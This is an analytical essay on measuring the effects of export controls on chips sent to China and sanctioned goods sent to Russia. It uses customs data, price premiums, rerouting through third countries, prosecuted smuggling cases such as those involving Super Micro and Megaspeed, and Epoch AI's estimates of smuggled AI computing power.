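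The standard errors in Hayakawa's regression are another reason for caution. The regression uses 27 million observations, but its estimate of the effect on American processors comes from a single series, the 69 monthly totals of American processor exports to China. The usual standard errors are reliable only when many separate series are affected, and are normally much too small when only one is. The results for Dutch equipment and Korean memory have the same weakness, so some findings marked as highly significant may not be.

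A placebo test would better show how unusual the processor result is. An analyst could apply the same equation to thousands of trade flows that no rule affected, such as German pumps sold to Brazil, and count how often they fell by 64 percent over the same months. If one in five did, the processor result would be unremarkable. Hayakawa does not report such a test. The 33 percent fall in American amplifier sales suggests that large relative declines occurred in products the rule was not aimed at.

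### The gap after August 2024

No regression study of the chip controls appears to use trade data from 2025 or 2026. The latest data in the studies described here are from August 2024, in the paper by Bonnet and colleagues. None of the studies covers the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, or the sale of H200s under the policy of January 2026.

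The H20 would be a promising subject because Washington stopped its sale to China on a known date and Nvidia reported how much it was selling. An analyst could compare Taiwan's monthly exports to China under 8542.31 and 8473.30 with its exports of the same goods to other countries. But the comparison would isolate the effect of the ban for only about four months, after which Washington began issuing licences while Beijing was discouraging purchases. Taiwan's exports to other countries were also growing quickly because of the AI boom, and the analyst would have to decide how much of that growth China would have shared without the ban.

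## Russia: controls written in customs codes

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia far more broadly than exports to China, and defined many of the restricted goods by HS code. American controls more commonly rely on a separate export control classification number (Shearron, *Russia Common High Priority List*, 2024), but for Russia, BIS wrote customs codes into the regulations. One rule added 522 six-digit codes, and everything under them then needed a licence to go to Russia or Belarus.

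Russia is a good test of what trade data can reveal when export controls are defined by customs codes. Almost all allied exports to Russia under a listed code are restricted, so researchers do not have to guess what share of the code the rules cover.

### The common high-priority list

The best-known set of codes is the common high-priority list. According to BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), the United States drew it up with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, and it has 50 six-digit codes for goods that Russia wants for its weapons programmes. Tier 1, the highest priority, has four codes, for processors, memory, amplifiers and "other" circuits, which together cover every kind of finished chip under heading 8542, from a washing machine controller to an accelerator. The lower tiers include radio equipment, navigation devices, bearings, lenses and computer-controlled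 machine tools.

The UK government warns in its *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) that the list is only part of the sanctions, and the allies did not all ban the same goods. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the Russian controls, matched the restrictions of 35 countries to about 6,000 ten-digit Russian codes and found little overlap between the EU's list and those of Australia, Canada or Taiwan. Where rules described goods in words, such as the Swiss sanctions on wristwatches above a certain price, the study had to treat the whole matching code as banned. Counting goods that were not banned should make the estimated effects too small.

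A more important limit is that the codes do not separate allied goods from Chinese ones. A bearing that a Chinese company makes and sells to Russia has the same code as a banned German bearing. Russia's total imports under a code therefore measure its access to that kind of product, and a recovery in the total does not by itself show that allied goods are getting past the controls.

### Replacing the missing Russian data

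Russia stopped publishing its trade statistics after the war began (Simola 2022, *Russian foreign trade after four months of war in Ukraine*). Many researchers have instead used its trading partners' export records, the exporter's half of the mirror method. Others obtained Russian customs declarations through unofficial channels. Each declaration gives a ten-digit code, a description of the goods, their weight and value, the companies involved, the country that made the goods, and the country that shipped them.

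The declarations are much more informative, and Egorov and colleagues found that the totals in them closely matched both Russia's official pre-war figures and its partners' records. But the copies available to researchers are incomplete after 2023, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report from the research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics. The report therefore uses partners' records, from countries that supply 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports overall. Coverage of high-priority goods must be lower, because the United Arab Emirates, which alone supplied about 5 percent of these goods in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. Western pressure also gives other countries a reason to hide sales to Russia. The report compares the partners' records with Russian declarations and finds substantial under-reporting, apparently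 in part by China and Hong Kong.

### How much Russia still imports

Early assessments were discouraging for the allies. KSE Institute (2024), working with the Yermak-McFaul group, an international panel of sanctions experts, found that Russia imported $8.77 billion of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions. Chips made up $2.06 billion of this, according to Re: Russia (2024), which puts China's share of production at 41 percent and America's at 25.5 percent. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) also concluded that imports were back near their pre-invasion level.

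The institute's recent figures look much better for the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the value of high-priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had increased Russia's need for these goods. Direct exports from the allies almost disappeared, and China's share rose from 25–30 percent to 75–85 percent.

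Part of the difference probably comes from the data. The 2024 study broke imports down by where the goods were produced, which requires importers' declarations, while the tracker relies on exporters' reports that miss some of the trade. The fall of more than half is therefore probably overstated. The periods also differ, and the tracker includes 2024 and 2025, when Washington was threatening foreign banks that financed the trade.

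Egorov and colleagues estimate the effect against a counterfactual, using difference-in-differences on declarations up to December 2023. They looked separately at direct sales, at sales through countries friendly to Russia, and at the total:

| Russian imports | Change relative to comparison trade |
|---|---|
| Goods from countries that had banned them | −55% |
| The same products from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey | +138% |
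| Sanctioned products from all countries | −27% |

The percentages start from different levels, so they cannot be added together. Friendly countries had supplied much less before the war, and their gains made up for only about half of the loss.

The 55 percent figure is approximate. To keep quarters with no trade, the researchers added 1 to every value before taking logarithms, so the size of the estimate depends partly on the units of measurement. The fall was still large when they left out the zeros. When they used partners' records instead of Russian declarations, the estimated fall in the total was larger than 27 percent, as one would expect if partners under-report.

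The declarations give both the country of origin and the shipping country, so Egorov and colleagues could also see where the extra goods from friendly countries were made. Nearly all of the increase was goods made elsewhere and rerouted, and about two thirds of it came from countries that had banned the sale. Chinese or Turkish products that replaced Western ones accounted for little of the increase. An exporting country's statistics cannot show this, since a German bearing re-exported from Turkey may look the same as a Turkish one.

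### Routes to Russia

Without customs declarations, researchers have to infer rerouting from unusual trade with Russia's neighbours. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) used monthly exports by six-digit product code. EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose as direct sales to Russia collapsed. To separate evasion from ordinary growth, the paper combined three comparisons: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and unsanctioned products, and exports to these three countries and to others.

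Chupilkin and colleagues also found that some goods went missing on the way. A European exporter can declare Kazakhstan as the destination and send a truck through Russia, where the cargo stays. The goods then appear in European exports but not in Kazakhstan's imports. In the later version of their paper, they attribute about half of the extra exports to this and find that the missing trade was 30 to 50 percent greater for sanctioned product groups, a pattern that sloppy record-keeping would be unlikely to produce.

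Even so, they calculate that these routes offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' impact. This is consistent with the finding that friendly countries replaced about half of the loss, because China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates lie outside the three-country route. In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) used six-digit data for 2019 to 2024 and also found a sharp fall in direct EU exports but limited evidence of rerouting through friendly countries. Ito had to infer rerouting by linking a transit country's purchases from the EU to its sales to Russia, a weaker test than reading the origin from a declaration.

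Turkey seems to be the main route by which European military goods reach Russia. More than a third of them pass through it, according to *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (2026), a Eunews report on a study by the German ifo institute. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) summarize that research in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*. They estimate that the EU bans raised trade costs by only 19 percent, whereas a fully enforced ban would make trade impossible. After enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries increased in early 2024, exports fell to 8 percent of their pre-war level. The Russian declarations that Egorov and colleagues used end just before this change.

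Chips reached Russia by a different route from most other goods. Before the war Russia bought Tier 1 chips mainly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. Purchases jumped to $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Hong Kong later became the largest supplier, but Risinger and colleagues found that its sales did not make up for the Dutch ones. They think many of these chips are Western products sold at a markup. China has been more successful as a replacement supplier of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. It supplied 95 percent of Russia's reported imports of them in 2025.

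China's share can also rise while its sales fall. For parts of radar, display and transmission equipment, its share rose from 39 to 81 percent because other suppliers had withdrawn, but the value of its sales fell by more than half because the whole trade had shrunk.

The monthly data also show how quickly sellers react to enforcement. India's exports to Russia of goods in one tier, mostly electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras, were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. They reached $137 million in August 2024 and fell to $7 million in September. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July. The September fall is consistent with a reaction to that warning, but exports peaked after it, so payments already under way or a last rush to ship may have contributed.

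### Higher prices as a tax

A control can have an effect even if the number of parts recovers. If Russia has to pay twice as much for the same chip, the control works like a tax whose proceeds go to the sellers and middlemen. The effect on quantity depends on how much more the buyer is willing to spend:

change in quantity = (1 + change in spending) / (1 + change in price) − 1

The evidence comes mainly from six-digit export tables that give value and quantity for each destination. Researchers compare the unit value of a country's exports to Russia with that of its exports to other countries under the same code, before and after the invasion.

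Korhonen and Simola, economists at the Bank of Finland, compared export prices using data from 14 countries. Chinese prices for sanctioned goods sent to Russia rose by 87 percent from 2021 to 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Russia's price therefore rose by about 72 percent relative to other buyers' (1.87 / 1.09). Turkish prices rose by 25 to 55 percent. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) conclude that the sanctions have limited Russia's access to goods. But they also found that some countries raised their prices to Russia for unsanctioned goods, so costs that affect all trade with Russia, such as those caused by payment difficulties, may explain part of the increase.

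For ball bearings, Fortune (2025) reports that the value of Chinese exports to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the average price doubled. Someone who looked only at value would have thought trade was booming. An unnamed Western official quoted by Charter97 (2025) argued that an 80 percent price rise almost halves what Russia can buy. That is right if Russia's budget is fixed, since the same money buys 56 percent as much (1 / 1.8). But Russia spent much more on bearings and the quantity fell by only 13 percent, so most of the damage was financial.

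The size of the mark-up depends heavily on which prices are compared. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that by 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300 percent, or four times what China's other customers paid. But across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. If the premium was 50 percent in 2023, about $2.9 billion of the $8.77 billion Russia spent on battlefield goods would have been mark-up.

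Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the sanctions caused the premiums. Their results depend on their choices to cap extreme prices and to weight by quantity, which gives cheap goods bought in bulk the most influence. Russia was already paying China more than other buyers did in 2021. The premium also did not rise immediately after December 2023, when the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled such payments.

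All of these figures use unit values, which change with product mix as well as price, and the sanctions probably changed the mix. A Russian factory that had bought precision bearings from Germany and cheap ones from China may now buy the best Chinese bearings, which would raise the average price Russia pays for Chinese bearings even if no seller raised its prices. Comparing Russia with China's other customers does not remove this problem, because those customers did not lose their German suppliers.

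Looking at all suppliers together has the opposite weakness, because a shift to cheaper goods can hide price increases. Suppose Russia bought equal numbers of German bearings at $10 and Chinese ones at $2, for an average of $6. If it now buys only the Chinese bearings, at $5, their price has risen two and a half times, but the average price has fallen by 17 percent. Egorov and colleagues found no relative increase in the value per kilogram of sanctioned goods, and they suggest lower quality as one explanation. EconPol (2024), a European network of economic research institutes, also found that Russia had shifted to lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan.

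A price index that follows each supplier separately avoids part of this problem. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, calculate that Russia's import prices rose 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022. Russia's new suppliers were cheaper than its old ones, so the increase did not come from switching to more expensive countries. Exporters raised their prices before freight by 9 percent on average, and freight and insurance added 3 percent. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the rise mainly to higher profit margins. They also find that other countries fully replaced two thirds of the strategic products Russia had lost.

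A considerable mark-up on Chinese goods seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Six-digit tables can't show whether Russia paid more for the same chip, but customs declarations include product descriptions, so a researcher could compare what Russian buyers paid for one part number before and after the invasion.

### Applying the methods to China

Most of the parts on the Russia list are ordinary, and several countries make substitutes. Russia makes few chips itself, so it has to import the substitutes, which then enter some country's export statistics. China can use Huawei accelerators made in its own factories, which don't cross a border. A fall in Russia's chip imports is therefore better evidence of lost access than a similar fall in China's.

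Weapons makers also need a steady supply of cheap parts, which creates a visible trade. The rise in India's sales from a few million dollars a month to $137 million was obvious. If an AI server costs $300,000, that sum would buy about 460 of them, but it would have been only 7 percent of Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025. Russia's entire monthly supply of Dutch chips before the war cost as much as 67 such servers. Normal fluctuations in Asian electronics trade can easily hide enough accelerators to matter to an AI company.

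China still publishes monthly imports by product and country, and Russia does not. But researchers know more about Russia for 2022 and 2023 because they have individual customs declarations. Egorov and colleagues matched these to company accounts by tax number. They found that firms that had relied on imports that were later banned lost 14 percent of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20 percent. These losses are evidence of the damage the controls were meant to cause. China's published tables do not name companies, so they cannot be used for a similar study.

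The controls on Russia cover whole customs codes, so a fall in allied exports under a code is close to the fall in exports of restricted goods. This may help explain why Hayakawa's estimate for American processors was larger for Russia than for China. But the fall also reflects financial sanctions and companies' decisions to leave Russia. When Egorov and colleagues removed shocks common to all of a country's trade with Russia, their estimates shrank substantially.

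The price method would transfer least well to China. Russian buyers pay a mark-up on goods whose normal price is fairly stable, while the average price of servers sold to China depends mostly on how many contain accelerators. A 50 percent mark-up would raise a $300,000 AI server to $450,000, but a switch from ordinary $10,000 servers to AI servers at their normal price would multiply the unit value by 30. To measure what the controls add to the cost of an accelerator in China, researchers would need prices for a named model.

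## Shipment records, court cases and estimates of computing power

Published customs tables omit company names and model numbers, but some other records include them. Individual customs declarations, procurement contracts, tax invoices, loan filings and court papers have shown particular chips in China or on the way there. These records cover a small and uneven part of the trade, but researchers have used them to estimate how much restricted computing power China has. Those estimates provide a check on the customs figures.

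### Declarations, contracts and invoices

In some countries, data companies obtain and sell customs declarations or shipping records. An entry usually gives the buyer, the seller, the value and a description of the goods, which may name the chip. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is a little less than one server with eight H100s might cost.

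That total is about 0.4 percent of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named and so missed any in shipments described only as "server".

Coverage also depends on which countries' records are for sale. A shipment from Taiwan through Singapore to Hong Kong will appear only if the records of at least one of the three are sold. The C4ADS findings include no shipments through Thailand, but prosecutors in a Florida case described a scheme that used Thailand and Malaysia and got 400 A100s to China, according to Fortune (2026). A list of the most common smuggling routes based on these records therefore partly reflects which countries' data is easiest to get.

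An earlier search by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public records, found even less: six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total.

Chinese buyers' procurement documents are another source of evidence, and C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 of them for a New York Times investigation. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions had bought in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Most private companies do not publish their contracts, so the method misses the biggest users of accelerators. Contracts also do not show when chips entered China. One state institute bought four A100s, which could have been in the country since before the controls began in 2022.

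According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, Bloomberg found tax invoices showing that Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 308 Super Micro and Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary. The price was $92 million, or about $299,000 per server. Bloomberg could not tell which chips the servers held or where they came from, but every chip they could have held needed an export licence at the time.

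These records also show the prices of specific chip models, which unit values cannot. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Sharetronic charged its subsidiary less, about $37,000 a chip if each server held eight chips, but a sale inside one corporate group may not reflect the market price.

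### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers to China without licences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. According to the press release, servers worth at least $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion figure covers all the servers the company bought, not only those that allegedly reached China, though prosecutors allege that most of the others went there too.

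Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant.

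The route explains why such a scheme might not show up in the usual comparison. Workers often assembled the servers in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A correct Chinese import declaration would list the United States as their origin, so they would not add to China's recorded imports from Malaysia, even if they had passed through it. But the $510 million of servers, about 1,700 at $300,000 each, moved within a few weeks. If importers declared them correctly, China's recorded server imports from the United States in May 2025 should far exceed the exports that American companies reported. If they do not, the servers must have entered under another code or origin, or without a declaration.

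### Megaspeed's imports and its data centres

Suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out accelerators in Southeast Asia, come from comparing its imports with the hardware found at its sites. According to the Thai news outlet Thairath, Bloomberg calculated from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors counted the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

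Some of the missing chips may not have been installed. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware but did not say how many chips it found there, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Others may have arrived after Nvidia's inspections. Malaysian records list at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 alone. If Bloomberg's total includes these chips and Nvidia's inspectors came before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the missing chips.

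Other evidence is harder to explain innocently. Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee under oath that site visits in Malaysia had found no evidence of diversion. Pressed further, he said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at some boxes of uninstalled chips (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*). He also conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which the industry had repeatedly denied was happening on a large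 scale.

None of this proves that Megaspeed's chips went to China. The United States added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November 2026 because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but the rule does not state that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs.

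In this case the customs declarations were more accurate than Nvidia's own records. Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through other hardware companies, and Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and server makers, so it does not necessarily know who ends up with them.

### One serial number in Shanghai

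A loan filing led to the Gigabyte server mentioned earlier. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged hardware in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the lender's filings included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, formerly controlled Megaspeed. Nvidia has always needed a licence to sell the rack's Blackwell chips to China.

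On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte announced that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The trace confirms that the serial number belongs to a real rack that went to Malaysia. The evidence that the rack is now in Shanghai is still the borrower's description of its collateral, though a borrower would take a considerable risk by pledging a machine it did not have.

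At the price of Megaspeed's November imports, about $45,000 a chip, the rack's 72 chips would be worth $3.2 million. About a thousand such racks would fill the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records. There may be more equipment at the same site, since Chinese central bank records list up to $270 million of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang used to raise money. Those records do not show that all of it was restricted.

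### From known cases to a national total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, which Epoch measures in 8-bit operations per second. Epoch reaches this figure in two ways, by estimating how many chips left legitimate supply chains and by estimating how many chips Chinese dealers sold.

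The diversion estimate starts with a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine tenths of that computing power. Epoch then allows for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. It assumes, for example, that somewhere between none and 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Finally, it corrects for smuggling that nobody has reported:

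total diverted = amount diverted in known cases / detection rate

The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch's central value is 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 80 percent, although one of its footnotes puts the upper end at 60 percent. Suppose that 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China, which is roughly what Epoch's central values imply:

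| Detection rate | Total diverted (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 50% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Epoch based its central detection rate of 25 percent partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct evidence for chips. That rate implies that undiscovered smuggling is three times as large as all the known cases combined. It may be too low, because two huge cases dominate the list and billion-dollar schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. But the Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for about two years before anyone was charged, so other large schemes could still be under investigation. Epoch's median estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

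The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raises the result to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years. The evidence is mostly what dealers told journalists, and dealers have a reason to exaggerate their stock.

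Epoch then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, which would be reasonable if the estimates' errors were independent. They are only partly independent, because several of the same smugglers appear in the evidence for both, so Epoch's interval is probably too narrow.

Two earlier estimates are lower but not very different:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
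|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The Washington think tank CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling, small orders through resellers and large orders through cloud companies set up as fronts. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for 2025, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method. Agreement among the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of the difference in computing power among them comes from Epoch's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled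 in 2025 were the newer Blackwell models.

American officials gave a much lower estimate in 2025, of about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. They gave it before the Super Micro indictment, which involved $510 million of servers. If each server cost $300,000 and held eight chips, that case alone would account for about 13,600 chips.

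### The Malaysian gap in chips

The same arithmetic turns the gap between Chinese and Malaysian server records, which Epoch AI's separate analysis put at about $3.2 billion for 2024 and 2025, into a number of chips. The answer depends on the price and on the model:

| Assumed contents | Price per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at a smuggler's price | $50,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
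| H100s in $300,000 servers | $37,500 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| Blackwell chips at Megaspeed's import price | $45,000 | 71,000 | about 180,000 |

In the last row, each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the ratio implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case. Even if the whole gap was smuggling, it would account for only 10 to 27 percent of Epoch's central estimate.

At $37,500 each, the roughly 450,000 smuggled chips that Epoch estimates would cost about $17 billion, more than five times the customs gap. Either most of them entered in ways that the gap does not capture, or Epoch's estimate is too high. The gap is therefore compatible with Epoch's estimate but does little to confirm it.

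### Revenue by billing location

Company accounts are an imperfect check because they can record sales by billing location. Nvidia, for example, said that most of the products behind its $10.1 billion of Singapore revenue went elsewhere. All Eyes on Wagner found Vietnamese trade data showing that A100s came from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. Company accounts could attribute such a sale to Singapore, while customs records would list a shipment from Taiwan to Vietnam.

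Nvidia has said that American customers accounted for 99 percent of the controlled data-centre revenue billed in Singapore. This figure doesn't show where the chips ended up, because an American server maker counts as an American customer wherever its servers go. If Super Micro's purchases were billed in Singapore, the 99 percent would include the chips in the servers that prosecutors say went to China.

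### Computing power that China does not import

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them abroad. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026, and Megaspeed's customers include Alibaba, so Chinese companies may have been lawfully using some of the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia did find. Fortune reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on servers there and planned to take the models home.

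Chinese companies could also own the chips abroad. A lawyer quoted in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* said they could get restricted chips relatively easily by setting up subsidiaries there, but sales to such subsidiaries have needed licences since October 2023.

No reliable total exists for this overseas capacity, but Malaysia's can be roughly estimated. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If a quarter of that half powered accelerators, and each H100 used 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, it would be enough for about 110,000 H100s. The quarter is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if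 it loses all access to computing power abroad.

China's import figures also leave out accelerators made in China, although some may be partly counted. CNAS notes that both SMIC and TSMC have made Huawei's Ascend chips, and that TSMC was under investigation for its role. Any that TSMC made in Taiwan would have entered China as imported chips before becoming part of a Chinese product. Epoch AI estimates domestic output from outside analysts' estimates for Huawei, and from revenue and production figures in the annual report of Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. CNAS looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and found that only two had used Chinese chips for training.

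### China's total by source

Epoch puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its other figures allow a rough division of the rest:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| H20s imported before the April 2025 licence requirement | 220,000 |
| Other legal imports and Chinese-made chips | about 0.9 to 1.1 million |
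| Total inside China | about 2 million |

The third row is a remainder calculated from Epoch's comparisons of smuggled chips with legal and domestic supply, so errors in the other rows affect it too. The total excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggled share would be about a fifth at the low end of Epoch's interval for smuggling and well over half at the high end.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent, and 6 percent of the inference capacity, with a range of 1 to 30 percent. These shares are much lower than Epoch's figure, which covers a longer period that includes 2025, when smuggling grew and the United States stopped H20 sales for several months.

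The H20 row also shows that trade value is a poor measure of computing power. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, about what the smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate would have cost at $37,500 each, but by Epoch's measure the smuggled chips supplied three times as much computing power. The gap is smaller for running finished models, where the H20's fast memory matters more. Even if every smuggled chip had been declared accurately, customs statistics in dollars would give the two groups almost equal weight.
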